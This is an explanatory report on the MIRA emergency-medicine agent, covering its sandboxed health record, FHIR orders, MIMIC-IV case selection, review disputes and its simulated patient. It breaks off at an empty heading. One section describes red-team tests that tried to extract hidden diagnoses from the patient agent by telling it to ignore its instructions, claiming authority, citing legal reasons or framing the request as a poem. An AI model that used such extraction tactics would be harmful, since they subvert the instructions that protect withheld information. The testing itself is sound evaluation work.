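# How the MIRA medical agent works inside a sandboxed electronic health record

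## What MIRA is and the terms needed to follow it

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an artificial intelligence system that works through emergency department cases inside an isolated copy of hospital record software. It questions a simulated patient, orders tests and reads the results, prescribes medication, requests procedures and admits the patient to the hospital. The cases came from the records of people treated at a Boston hospital years earlier, and MIRA treated no real patients. Jakob N. Kather's team at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center (EKFZ) for Digital Health in Dresden built the system, and physicians at Heidelberg University Hospital carried out part of the clinical evaluation. *Nature* published the study on 17 June 2026 as *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, with the physician Dyke Ferber as first author.

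Before MIRA, most medical uses of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were limited to answering a doctor's typed questions with text. Kather's team wanted to know whether a model that could also act in the record could manage a whole emergency visit as well as a physician. On the team's cases, it diagnosed more accurately than the physicians it was compared with. In *AI agent MIRA*, its announcement of the study, EKFZ for Digital Health describes the system as a co-pilot for routine tasks, and Kather says ultimate responsibility lies with physicians. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center classed MIRA as a research development, distinct from the systems used in real hospitals.

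### The record and what a doctor does in it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to store patient data and place orders. Suppose a man arrives in the emergency department with a cough and a fever. The doctor opens his record and reads why he came and what was found at earlier visits. She asks about his symptoms and regular medicines, listens to his chest and types in her findings. Then she selects blood tests from a list, which sends the order to the laboratory, and fills in a request for a chest scan with the type of scan, the part of the body and a brief note on what she suspects. The results arrive in the same record. If they point to pneumonia, she prescribes an antibiotic with its dose, route and interval, enters the medicines he already takes at home, and either discharges him or admits him with a working diagnosis.

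Nearly every decision in that visit ends up as an entry or an order in the record, so a program that can read and write there could in principle do much of the desk work. It could not physically examine the patient, so when MIRA "examines" someone, it retrieves the findings that the treating doctors wrote down at the time.

MIRA works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of electronic health record software whose orders don't reach any laboratory, pharmacy or operating theatre. The physicians in the comparison used the same sandbox through a screen with menus, checkboxes and a chat window. MIRA called the functions behind that screen directly.

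### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop and lets it choose each action based on the results of earlier ones. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents in a virtual health record, describes a typical loop. At each turn, the model receives its instructions and the complete history of the exchange. It may reason before writing one or more requests for action. Ordinary software carries these out and adds the results to the history for the next turn.

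Each such request is a tool call. A tool is an action that the developers have defined in advance, with set parameters for the model to fill in. The supplementary information to the *Nature* paper gives a chest scan as an example. MIRA calls the imaging tool with three parameters: the modality (CT), the region (chest) and a short clinical note. In the note, MIRA lists cough, breathlessness, fever and weak breath sounds and asks the radiologist to rule out pneumonia. The tool returns a written radiology report that describes a dense consolidation in the upper left lung, a typical sign of pneumonia. MIRA works from this report, as many doctors on a ward do, and never sees the scan itself.

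A call with its parameters filled in is an order, and software can check whether the hospital scans the requested region or whether a dose has a unit. A sentence such as "a chest CT would be useful here" is advice that a person still has to turn into an order. A model can also get the call wrong by choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a value the program needs to run.

### FHIR, the format of the orders

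Hospitals buy software from different companies, and these programs need a common format to exchange data. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire") is the standard one, and large vendors such as Epic and Oracle Health support it. FHIR divides medical information into units called resources, such as a patient, a request for a drug, or a single laboratory result (an "observation"). Each resource has named fields, many of which take codes from shared vocabularies, such as LOINC for laboratory tests and RxNorm for drugs.

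To test kidney function, MIRA lists creatinine among the blood values it requests, and the tool sends the request to the FHIR server that holds the case. In the team's example, the server returns an observation with a value of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre and a normal range of 0.5 to 1.2, so the value is slightly high. Because the test has a standard code, any other program that follows the standard can identify the number as a creatinine value, even if the hospital's own screens use a different name.

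One referee counted the choice of FHIR among the study's major strengths because it gives a practical way to connect such an agent to existing hospital systems. That is fair as far as the format goes, but a hospital would still have to grant access, set permissions and decide who signs the orders. Another referee noticed that the first manuscript wrongly said physicians' actions must adhere to the standard. Hospitals and their software suppliers are responsible for complying with FHIR, and physicians rarely need to know it exists.

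### MIMIC-IV, the source of the cases

The patients come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. MIRA's team used admissions from 2008 to 2019. Researchers can use the database for free after registering, completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. A record typically holds laboratory values, radiology reports, a list of the medicines the patient took before admission and a free-text discharge letter. In the letters, underscores replace the identifying details that the curators removed, and MIRA's simulated patient is instructed to ignore these gaps.

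MIMIC-IV does not come in FHIR format by default. Because most FHIR datasets available to researchers held invented patients, a separate project, *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR*, converted a demonstration portion of the database. For MIRA, the Dresden team prepared 574 cases with eight main diagnoses, from appendicitis to pancreatic cancer, and loaded them into its own FHIR environment.

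Because the records are old, the outcome of each case is known. What the Boston doctors ordered, prescribed and finally diagnosed serves as the standard for scoring, here called the chart reference. But if MIRA orders a test that nobody had run, there is no result to return. In the example above, C-reactive protein, a common marker of inflammation, came back as "N/A" for this reason. The chart reference also records what one hospital did, which may not have been the best care. Partly for that reason, the team had ten physicians work through 311 of the cases under the same conditions. The board-certified group had four board-certified specialists, and the mixed-experience group had four residents and two specialists. Within each group, one doctor handled each case.

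### From an oncology agent to MIRA

MIRA grew out of earlier work on an oncology agent, which members of the same team described in a 2024 preprint and published in *Nature Cancer* the following June. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and can use a program that outlines tumours on scans, others that predict genetic changes from microscope images of tissue, a database of cancer mutations, web search and a calculator. It can also look up passages in a library of about 6,800 medical documents. For one patient, the agent ran the outlining program on scans from two dates, then passed both areas to the calculator and found that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14, though nobody had told it to use the tools in that order.

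The team tested this agent on 20 simulated patients. GPT-4 with tools supplied 87.2% of the 109 statements that experts expected in a complete answer, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. The agent made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. Two freely downloadable models of the time did far worse. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B completed 7.8%, often because they chose the right tool but filled in its parameters incorrectly. Twenty cases written by the developers are weak evidence for clinical use, and the experts rated 6 of the agent's 245 answer paragraphs as harmful. Still, the gap between GPT-4 with and without tools is large enough to show convincingly that tools changed what the model could do.

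The oncology agent had an easier starting point than MIRA, though. It received questions along with a written case summary that contained most of the patient's history. It did not interview a patient or place orders. MIRA starts with little more than the complaint that brought the patient in and has to get the rest by interviewing the patient or placing orders.

The system was called AIDOC when the team submitted the new study. In the second round of review, a referee asked for a different name because Aidoc is also an established company that sells AI software for radiology, with products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The team chose MIRA. The system therefore appears as AIDOC in the earlier letters of the peer review file, which *Nature* published alongside the paper, and as MIRA in the later ones. In the same file, one referee disputes the description "fully autonomous".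 The team has since given the name MIRA-v2 to a set of test cases, which is a benchmark and not a second version of the agent.

### The model underneath

MIRA runs on GPT-4o, according to the peer review file. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so it is old as of December 2026. MIRA's results reflect what a model of that generation could do with these tools.

A September 2026 paper from Kather's group, *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues), reports on a related agent that also interviews a simulated patient and calls clinical tools. The group ran it on OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 and on four open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. On MIRA-v2, a set of 551 cases covering seven diagnoses, GPT-5.2 reached 90.7% diagnostic accuracy and the best open-weight model, Qwen-3.5, reached 90.0%. These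 scores are not directly comparable with MIRA's own, which came from a different case set. But the open-weight result contrasts sharply with the oncology study two years earlier, in which the open models could barely call a tool.

OpenAI does not disclose GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have seen MIMIC-IV records before the test. The team considers this unlikely, given the access rules, but cannot rule it out and accepts that the results may be an upper bound. GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, for several of the measures. After a referee worried that it would favor answers phrased in its own style, the team had a board-certified physician check each kind of judgment. They found high agreement and no systematic bias towards MIRA or the doctors.

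### Where MIRA stands among similar systems

Unlike similar systems, MIRA both talks with the patient and places orders in a record, choosing from more than 85,000 options. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the subject of another *Nature* paper that week, also talks with patients. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how it follows a patient over several visits and writes a management plan in line with clinical guidelines. Someone else must enter the orders. *MedAgentBench* (2025) is a test environment in FHIR format with 100 patient profiles, in which an agent carries out 100 separate record tasks written by physicians. GPT-4o led its first results, completing 72% of the tasks. The agent does not interview a patient or handle a whole visit from complaint to admission. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works toward a diagnosis in steps, requesting one piece of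 information after another, while one of its components tracks the cost. According to the MIRA paper, it works on published case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and a language model makes up plausible results for tests that the report lacks. Its requests create no orders in a hospital record. The MIRA paper also mentions a tool from OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health that, unlike MIRA, is in use with real patients. It flags possible mistakes within the clinics' record software, and the clinicians make every decision and place every order themselves.

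## How past hospital cases become a record that answers

MIRA's sandbox can return only what someone in Boston measured or wrote down at the time. The choice of cases therefore determines much of what MIRA can find out and how hard the diagnoses are.

### Selecting the cases

The Dresden team started with a program that searched MIMIC-IV by International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes, which hospitals use to report diagnoses for statistics and billing. The program collected the patients with a code for one of eight conditions, then linked their laboratory values, radiology reports and other data by patient number.

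The team wanted cases in which the emergency department's diagnosis matched the discharge diagnosis. It explains in the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* that neither diagnosis was enough alone. Hospitals sometimes choose discharge codes for administrative or billing reasons, and a patient can come in with one illness and develop another on the ward. Emergency doctors have to make a diagnosis before all the results are in, and some of these early diagnoses turn out to be wrong.

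This rule keeps scoring clean, but it excludes patients whose emergency doctors first suspected something else, and those tend to be the hard cases. The remaining patients are probably easier to diagnose than typical patients with the same eight conditions.

Physicians then reviewed 600 of the cases by hand, using a screen that showed everything the database held on each patient. They knew the coded diagnosis and asked whether a clinician could have reached it with the first day's information alone. For each condition they had a minimum list of evidence, taken from medical guidelines. Pneumonia required a chest image, and pancreatitis required a measurement of lipase, an enzyme that leaks into the blood when the pancreas is inflamed. They dropped a case only if two experienced physicians agreed that essential data were missing, which removed 26 cases and left 574.

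| Diagnosis | What it is | Cases kept | Cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | Inflammation of the appendix | 148 | 1 |
| Cholecystitis | Inflammation of the gallbladder | 129 | 15 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Blood clot in the arteries of the lung | 90 | 0 |
| Diverticulitis | Inflammation of small pouches in the wall of the colon | 54 | 0 |
| Pancreatitis | Inflammation of the pancreas | 52 | 1 |
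| Urinary tract infection | Infection of the bladder, kidneys or connecting tubes | 49 | 3 |
| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung tissue | 29 | 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | Malignant tumour of the pancreas | 23 | 0 |
| Total | | 574 | 26 |

Most of these conditions are common in emergency departments. The team chose them to match frequent complaints such as abdominal pain, which accounts for about 13 million emergency visits a year in the United States. The team also added pancreatic cancer, a rare reason for an emergency visit, to test how MIRA handles an uncommon and serious condition.

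One referee objected that the team had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, even though ambiguity is normal in real medicine. The team replied that it had kept patients with vague complaints and removed only those with gaps in the data. Its main example is a patient with pneumonia who arrives from another hospital with a chest X-ray on a disc. The Boston doctors could look at that image, but MIMIC-IV contains only their own hospital's examinations, so the sandbox would have no chest image. The team is right about these 26 cases, because no physician could have confirmed pneumonia under those conditions either. But the team removed 6 of the 35 pneumonia cases, or 17%, compared with 4% of the reviewed cases overall. The referee's objection applies better to the earlier rule that the two diagnoses had to agree.

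The team handled the pancreatic cancer cases differently. Many of these patients also came with reports from elsewhere, but their discharge letters quoted the findings. The team extracted the earlier results into a summary for each of the 23 patients, leaving out anything from the current stay, and gave MIRA a tool to look up the summaries. Some summaries mention a mass in the pancreas or a tissue sample result, so they already contain a good part of the diagnosis.

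### How reliable the recorded diagnoses are

The referees also asked whether the diagnoses in the database were correct. In response, a board-certified physician with emergency experience reviewed 90 of the cases, with access to the history and the first test results, and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time.

In a later check, Zhang and colleagues from the same research group reused all the cases except pancreatic cancer and had physicians judge 181 of them without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent and which from the hospital. The physicians accepted both diagnoses in 81.8% of these cases and only the agent's in another 4.4%.

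In one case, the record gave the diagnosis as diverticulitis, but the agent consistently answered epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of the small tags of fat on the outside of the colon. The radiology report supported the agent's answer. ICD-9, the older version of ICD in use at the time, had no code for this condition, so the hospital had filed it under a related one. In another case, the record listed cholecystitis as the main diagnosis and pancreatitis as a second one. The agent answered pancreatitis because the patient's lipase was very high, and it got no credit.

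Errors of this kind limit how high any agent or physician can score. They are too few to overturn a large difference between the two, but they make the perfect agreement in the first check look optimistic.

### Following a request through the system

To order the chest CT from the previous section, the tool puts MIRA's choices, "CT" and "chest", and its note to the radiologist into the fields of a FHIR request, then sends the request to a server that the team runs locally. It uses standard web commands, with POST to create a new entry, PUT to update an existing one and GET to fetch one. At this point the server holds an order, much as a hospital's server would after a doctor clicked "submit".

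The software then looks for a chest CT among the patient's stored results. If it finds one, it posts the report to the server as a FHIR observation. The tool fetches the observation and passes its text to MIRA, which can use it to choose the next step. Each stage can take several seconds.

MIRA gets back an ordinary radiology report, with unimportant findings alongside important ones. The report in the team's example lists a dense area in the left lung that suggests pneumonia, along with calcified lymph nodes, a small calcified scar and some collapsed tissue at the base of both lungs. It also notes that the aorta looks normal and that there is no fluid around the lungs. MIRA has to work out which of these findings explains the cough and fever.

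MIRA's note to the radiologist doesn't affect what the sandbox returns. A Boston radiologist wrote the report years earlier to answer a Boston doctor's question, and the same text comes back whatever MIRA writes. In a real hospital, the note matters. To look for a clot in the lung, for example, staff must inject contrast dye and time the scan so that the dye is in the lung arteries. MIRA's request has no separate field for this, so the note is the only place to ask for it. The sandbox returns the stored chest CT, whichever kind it was. It can therefore test whether MIRA orders the right scan, but it can reveal little about whether MIRA's note asks the right question.

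Requests for blood tests work the same way but are longer. Doctors usually order these tests in panels, so one click on "complete blood count" returns about a dozen values. The team removed the panels and made both MIRA and the physicians choose each value separately from a list of about 250. This stops a single click from counting as a dozen correct choices, but it also makes the task more tedious for the physicians than it would be at work.

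In the team's example, MIRA requests a long list of blood tests, from haematocrit to D-dimer. The white blood cell count comes back as 13.6 thousand per microlitre (the normal upper limit is 10.0), and 77.9% of the cells are neutrophils (the limit is 71%). High values of both are common in bacterial infections. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, is slightly low at 13.1 grams per decilitre. MIRA has to interpret these values itself. Albumin and D-dimer, a test that helps doctors rule out blood clots, come back as "N/A", as C-reactive protein did. Without a D-dimer result, MIRA has to judge the risk of a clot in some other way.

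An agent can diagnose without FHIR. When Zhang and colleagues reused MIRA's cases, they left FHIR out, and their tools passed the stored results to the agent as plain text. They were studying diagnostic reasoning, so they did not need to model how the agent would connect to a hospital.

### The six coding systems

LOINC and RxNorm are two of the six coding systems that MIRA's sandbox uses, according to the supplementary information. The team wrote scripts to translate the database's own labels into them.

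Three of the systems deal with drugs, and they differ in how closely they identify one. Ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that doctors often give for pneumonia, has a code in each:

- RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, gives a drug one identity across its brand names and can also specify the strength and form. It lets software recognise that two differently worded orders are for the same medicine.
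- The National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a product as sold in the United States, down to the manufacturer and the size of the package. Vials of ceftriaxone from two companies have different codes. A pharmacy needs this level of detail to manage its stock, but a doctor choosing an antibiotic rarely does.
- The Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification (ATC), which the World Health Organization maintains, groups drugs by what they treat and how they work. The code for ceftriaxone is J01DD04. The J stands for drugs against infections throughout the body, J01 for antibacterials and J01DD for the third-generation cephalosporins, the family that ceftriaxone belongs to. With these codes, a program can find every antibiotic on a patient's list without knowing their names.

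LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), the system for tests, has separate codes for creatinine in blood and creatinine in urine, which a program could otherwise confuse. SNOMED CT is a much broader vocabulary of clinical terms, including diseases, symptoms, body parts and procedures. Its codes can show that a patient has pneumonia and, separately, that the pneumonia is in the left upper lobe.

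OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) began as a project to make records from different hospitals comparable for research. It provides a common layout for the data and a large vocabulary that links codes from different coding systems. If one hospital records drugs with NDC codes and another uses RxNorm, OMOP's tables can match them.

Codes can make an order unambiguous, but the order can still be wrong. For example, a correctly coded request for ceftriaxone can be for a patient who is allergic to it.

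### Rules that shape the simulation

The sandbox returns only the earliest result of each test, from the first day of the stay, because the team wanted MIRA to meet each patient as an emergency doctor would, before treatment. Later results could reveal the effects of treatment. For example, a white cell count from the third day might show that an antibiotic had worked. But doctors also learn from repeating a test. If they suspect internal bleeding, they measure haemoglobin again after a few hours to see whether it has fallen. MIRA cannot do this, and neither could the physicians in the comparison.

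If MIRA requests a test that was never done, it gets back "N/A" or a sentence saying that the examination could not be performed. Suppose MIRA suspects an inflamed gallbladder and orders an ultrasound, the usual first choice, but the Boston doctors had done a CT instead. The ultrasound request fails, and MIRA has to decide on its own to request the CT. The instructions for MIRA's planning step include preparing alternatives for such cases, with CT in place of an unavailable ultrasound as the example.

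A missing result can make a diagnosis much less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe a patient with a urinary tract infection whose record contained no urinalysis, the basic test for that condition. Their agent gave different diagnoses when they ran the case several times. The case also shows that the physicians' review did not remove every patient who lacked an important test.

The tool that looks up the physical examination takes no parameters, so MIRA doesn't choose where to press or what to listen to. A real examination depends on skill and on knowing what to look for, and the sandbox doesn't test either. The referee who objected to the missing ambiguity also asked why the team included this step, since doctors will go on examining patients themselves. The team agreed that doctors will, but wanted MIRA to have to ask for the findings, as a clinician does, rather than receive all the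 facts at the start, as in most tests of language models.

MIRA receives scans as written reports, so a radiologist has already done the difficult work of interpreting them. When a report describes an inflamed appendix, the agent has little left to diagnose. Zhang and colleagues also looked at a patient with early appendicitis who had typical symptoms but a normal CT. Their agent got the diagnosis right, but its answers were less consistent across repeated runs. The sandbox also lacks photographs, scanned letters and handwritten notes, which the team lists as possible additions.

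Finally, nothing that MIRA prescribes affects the patient. One patient in the set had diabetes and a potassium level of 7.0, far above the normal limit of 5.4 and high enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. MIRA ordered insulin with glucose, a standard emergency treatment that moves potassium from the blood into the cells. On a ward, staff would then recheck the potassium and also check the blood sugar, because insulin can push it dangerously low. The sandbox only records the order for scoring, so the potassium stays at 7.0, and even ten times the dose would not have harmed the patient.

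### The objection that this world is too tidy

These rules drew one of the sharpest criticisms in the peer review file. The first referee called the environment static and sanitized because time hardly matters, beds and scanners are never short, and the data contain little ambiguity. All the cases also fit one of eight diagnoses, whereas emergency doctors see many people with several problems at once or no clear diagnosis.

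The referee proposed a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which a clinician would secretly play the part of the record and answer MIRA's requests live. If MIRA ordered a test that the Boston doctors had never run, the clinician would supply a realistic result. The clinician could also delay a scan or say that a machine was busy, to see whether MIRA changed its plan.

The team defended returning "N/A" for missing results as a safety measure. The alternative is to invent results, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO does. A language model would have to understand how illnesses and drugs affect one another to do that properly for a patient with several illnesses. One patient in the set took 26 medicines, and a small mistake about any of them could affect all of MIRA's later decisions. Someone would also have to check the invented results, which the team considers extremely hard. The team compared "N/A" to a broken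 laboratory machine or a spoiled blood sample, when a doctor has to manage without the result or find another way.

On the other points, the team answered that the patients kept all their other illnesses and medicines, and that the eight diagnoses served only to select and score the cases. Results arrive only after MIRA orders them, so it still has to decide what to do first. The team also counted the few seconds the server takes as a natural delay. It called the live experiment an excellent idea for a separate study, but said the present study needed a test others could repeat on hundreds of cases. To strengthen that study, the team added the board-certified group and a physician's safety review. The referee did not raise the matter in later rounds.

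The team has the stronger case on invented results. If a second model made up the missing values, MIRA's score would depend partly on that model, and nobody could tell which of the two had made a mistake. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some indirect support. When they removed the medical history from the simulated patient's instructions, so that it had to make up its symptoms, the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. That is an extreme case, since the simulated patient knew nothing about the real one. Invented results would presumably be better, though still not true, if the model had read the whole file.

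The comparison with a broken machine is less convincing. Machines fail more or less at random, but "N/A" appears where MIRA departs from what the Boston doctors did, so an agent can get blanks for choosing different but equally good tests. Whether a result comes back also hints at what those doctors suspected. If a D-dimer value comes back, someone in Boston was probably worried about a clot. The physicians compared with MIRA faced the same blanks and could pick up the same hints, so the rule is fair to both sides. But it makes accuracy in the sandbox a weaker guide to accuracy in a hospital, where every reasonable test has a result.

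The referee is right about time. A delay of a few seconds tests nothing, because the patient's condition is the same afterwards. In a real emergency department, a two-hour wait for a scan can endanger a bleeding patient, and a good doctor may act before the result arrives. The sandbox cannot show whether MIRA would notice a patient getting worse or stop a treatment that was doing harm. A live experiment on all 574 cases would have been impractical, and two clinicians might have invented different results for the same test, but a few dozen cases would have given a first idea of how MIRA responds when a patient's condition changes.

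Kather, MIRA's senior author, has made much the same criticism of the field as a whole. In March 2026, three months before the MIRA study came out, he, Luo, Kim and colleagues argued in *A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* that current tests of medical language models miss how one decision leads to the next. They propose a simulated hospital with two linked parts. One would track beds, staff and equipment, so that an extensive work-up for one patient could use up capacity that another needs. The other would simulate the course of the disease and the response to treatment, so that a late diagnosis could let the patient deteriorate. The agent would still have to act through a realistic health record, and its score would reflect both how the patients fared and how well the hospital ran.

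That would answer most of the referee's complaint, but it is only a proposal. It also brings back a difficulty the MIRA team raised in its own defence. The simulator would have to invent how a patient responds to a drug the real patient never received, and someone would have to check that the invented response is medically sound.

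## The simulated patient MIRA questions

Emergency doctors learn much of what they need to know by talking to the patient. In MIRA's sandbox, a second language model, called the patient agent, plays the patient and replies in text to MIRA's typed questions. The physicians in the comparison questioned the same patient agent. Its answers are newly generated each time, unlike the sandbox's stored laboratory values, so it can contradict itself or give away the diagnosis. The team had to check for both problems.

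### What the patient agent receives and how it answers

For each case, the patient agent receives the chief complaint (the symptom that brought the patient in), the documented history of the illness and a list of the medicines the patient took at home. MIRA receives only the chief complaint at first.

The supplementary information to *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* contains the full instructions for the patient agent. It must behave like a real patient in a Boston emergency department and speak in simple words, without medical jargon. To a closed question, such as whether the pain gets worse after eating, it should give only the answer. To an open question, it should reply in one to three sentences and keep the rest for later. When MIRA asks about medicines, the patient agent reads from the medication list, including any doses and frequencies listed. If a dose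 is missing, it says it doesn't know. Some of the Boston lists carry a warning that they may be inaccurate, but the patient agent must ignore this and treat the list as correct. This keeps doubts about the list from affecting the scores, since home medication is one of the tasks the team measured.

The patient agent isn't allowed to add anything to the history, so it denies any symptom the history doesn't mention. For example, MIRA might suspect a clot in the lung and ask about calf pain, since these clots often start in the leg veins. If the Boston doctor wrote nothing about the legs, the patient agent will say no, even if the real patient's calf hurt. MIRA can tell from an "N/A" that a test result is missing, but an unfounded "no" looks like evidence against a clot. Doctors tend to write down the negative answers that matter most, so these answers probably change few diagnoses, but none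 of the team's checks could have detected a false denial.

Simulated patients of this kind predate MIRA. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) took questions from a medical licensing exam and made language models work toward each answer by interviewing a patient and ordering tests. In the worst cases, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of its level on the written questions. A written summary evidently removes much of the difficulty, which is a good reason to make MIRA question a patient. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, still uses AgentClinic and by default allows the model playing the doctor 20 turns of conversation.

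### Why a leak would spoil the test

The history comes from the discharge letter, which a doctor wrote at the end of the hospital stay. In the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the team stresses that the patient agent never receives the whole letter or the account of the hospital stay. But the patient agent's instructions warn that even the history may mention procedures in the emergency department, or treatments and diagnoses from later in the stay. They tell the model to ignore these and never reveal them to the doctor. Keeping these details from the doctor therefore depends partly on how well a language model follows an instruction to withhold information it can see.

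A history of stomach pain might end with a note that a CT in the emergency department showed appendicitis. If the patient agent repeated this, MIRA could make the diagnosis without ordering a scan, and its diagnostic accuracy would mean very little. The physicians would get the same information, so the leak would also hide real differences between them and MIRA.

One referee accepted the team's reasons for using a simulated patient but wanted proof that it worked. In the second round, the referee wrote that the team should at a minimum show that the patient agent doesn't give away diagnostic information, even under hostile questioning, and that it answers differently worded questions consistently and accurately. The team then ran the experiments described below.

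### Asking the same thing in other words

The team had a language model reword questions that MIRA and the physicians had asked during the study, without changing their meaning. For each question, they started a fresh copy of the patient agent, loaded the conversation up to the original question and asked the reworded version instead. A physician compared the two answers in 622 pairs and found 618 (99.4%) consistent. An LLM judge using written rules rated 615 consistent.

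Those rules are lenient, because a pair fails only if the two answers could not both be true of the same patient at the same time. If the patient agent mentions a fever in reply to one wording but not the other, the pair passes, even though MIRA would learn of the fever in only one of the conversations. The experiment shows convincingly that rewording a question rarely makes the patient agent contradict itself, but it can't show how much MIRA's wording affects what it finds out.

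The physician also compared the answers with the documented history and found that 583 of the 587 original answers and 583 of the 588 answers to reworded questions were faithful to it. These totals exclude replies with no medical content, such as "thank you". The LLM judge accepted slightly fewer: 576 of 585 original answers and 574 of 587 answers to reworded questions.

Most of the rules for this comparison are sensible. The patient agent doesn't have to report things that only an examination or a scan would reveal, and it may deny a current symptom that the real patient had years ago. It fails if it claims to take no medicines when the history lists daily metformin, a diabetes drug. But denying a symptom absent from the history counts as faithful, so the invented "no" about calf pain would pass.

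### Trying to get the diagnosis out of the patient

The team audited all 933 conversations from the comparison with physicians. These cover 311 cases, each with one conversation for MIRA and one for each of the two physician groups. The team checked whether the patient agent leaked a diagnosis, or a conclusion about one, that a patient could not have known on arrival, and found no leaks.

In 31 conversations (3.3%), the patient agent mentioned results from before the emergency visit. The team counted these separately, because real patients often know such results and talk about them. They all came from three of the eight diagnoses:

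| Diagnosis | Conversations | With earlier results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 63 | 14 | 22.2% |
| Urinary tract infection | 135 | 11 | 8.1% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 135 | 6 | 4.4% |

These answers are realistic, because someone whose own doctor has already found a mass on a scan would normally tell the emergency doctor. But they can make a case much easier. This hardly matters for pancreatic cancer, because MIRA can look up the earlier results anyway. The answers also gave MIRA no advantage over the physicians. The simulated patient mentioned earlier results in 8 of MIRA's 311 conversations, compared with 7 for the board-certified group and 16 for the mixed-experience group.

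The team found no leaks in 933 conversations and calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.4%. That calculation treats the conversations as independent, but each patient history was used three times. Counting only the 311 patients raises the upper limit to about 1.2%. Even at that rate, leaks could explain only a tiny part of MIRA's diagnostic accuracy.

The team also tried to make the patient agent reveal the diagnosis by sending it 11 different messages in each of 80 cases, with ten cases per diagnosis. In some messages, they asked for all possible diagnoses or told the agent to ignore its instructions. In others, they claimed to be a superior, gave a legal reason, or disguised the request as a poem or a private conversation between colleagues. None of the 880 replies revealed a diagnosis.

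Patients mentioned earlier results in 119 of the 880 replies. All 119 came from just 11 patients, nine of them with pancreatic cancer. These 11 patients mentioned their results in nearly every reply. Eleven messages to one patient are much less informative than one message to each of eleven patients, so the experiment was smaller than the 880 replies suggest.

The messages were also narrow. They asked for diagnoses or suspicions, but none asked directly about procedures or treatment during the hospital stay, which the patient agent must also keep secret. Mentioning an operation to remove the appendix would reveal as much as saying "appendicitis". Still, the 933 ordinary conversations are reassuring, and they are the more important evidence because neither MIRA nor the physicians had any reason to trick the patient.

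### Changing the patient

In the first round of review, another referee asked how MIRA would cope with patients who spoke a different language or had a different personality. The team took 80 cases, again ten for each diagnosis, and ran each one six times, giving the patient agent a different added instruction each time. They then compared MIRA's diagnoses in these 480 runs with its diagnoses for the unaltered patients.

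| Change to the patient | Correct out of 80 | Accuracy | Right before, now wrong | Wrong before, now right | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75 | 94% | | | |
| Very anxious about a fatal diagnosis | 74 | 92% | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Speaks only German | 71 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Speaks only French | 70 | 88% | 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Mentions a friend with similar symptoms who had cancer | 70 | 88% | 7 | 2 | 0.55 |
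| Insists on being healthy | 69 | 86% | 8 | 2 | 0.55 |
| States a different sex | 67 | 84% | 9 | 1 | 0.13 |

The statistical test uses only the patients whose result changed. When the patient stated a different sex, MIRA lost nine correct diagnoses and gained one. If the stated sex made no real difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. This uncorrected p-value is below the usual 5% threshold, but the team made six comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look striking by luck. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by six, giving 13%, so none of the six drops was significant after correction.

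Accuracy was lower with all six changes, so the team went too far in telling the referee that it had seen no loss of performance in these experiments. For the stated sex, the plausible range runs from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a loss of 17.5. A result that misses the threshold in a small experiment is compatible with no effect or with one large enough to matter in a hospital. The six drops are not independent evidence of harm, because the team measured all of them against the same baseline. If MIRA was a little lucky with the unaltered patients, every change would look harmful. Zhang and colleagues saw a related agent give different diagnoses when they repeated the same case, so some of the changed results may be ordinary variation. The team could have measured this variation by running the unaltered patients a second time.

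With only ten cases per diagnosis, the experiment could detect only a very large drop in accuracy for any single diagnosis. Each patient changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. In cholecystitis, accuracy fell from 100% to 60% when the patient kept mentioning the friend with cancer. Four patients went from right to wrong and none went the other way, but a split that uneven happens by chance one time in eight. After correction for six comparisons, eight of the ten patients would have had to go wrong, with none improving, for the drop to be significant. The result doesn't establish that cholecystitis is safe from this kind of influence or that MIRA is especially prone to it there, but it is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more cholecystitis patients.

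The drop in performance when the patient's stated sex changed is also hard to interpret. The instruction changed only what the patient agent said, so the examination notes and scan reports would still have described the original patient. For example, a scan report for a patient who was now supposedly a man might mention a uterus. MIRA may have done worse because of such contradictions rather than because it treated men and women unequally.

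MIRA diagnosed every case of appendicitis and pancreatic cancer correctly with all six changes. The test results and scan reports were the same as before, and they are often enough to diagnose these conditions whatever the patient believes.

### The "perfect historian"

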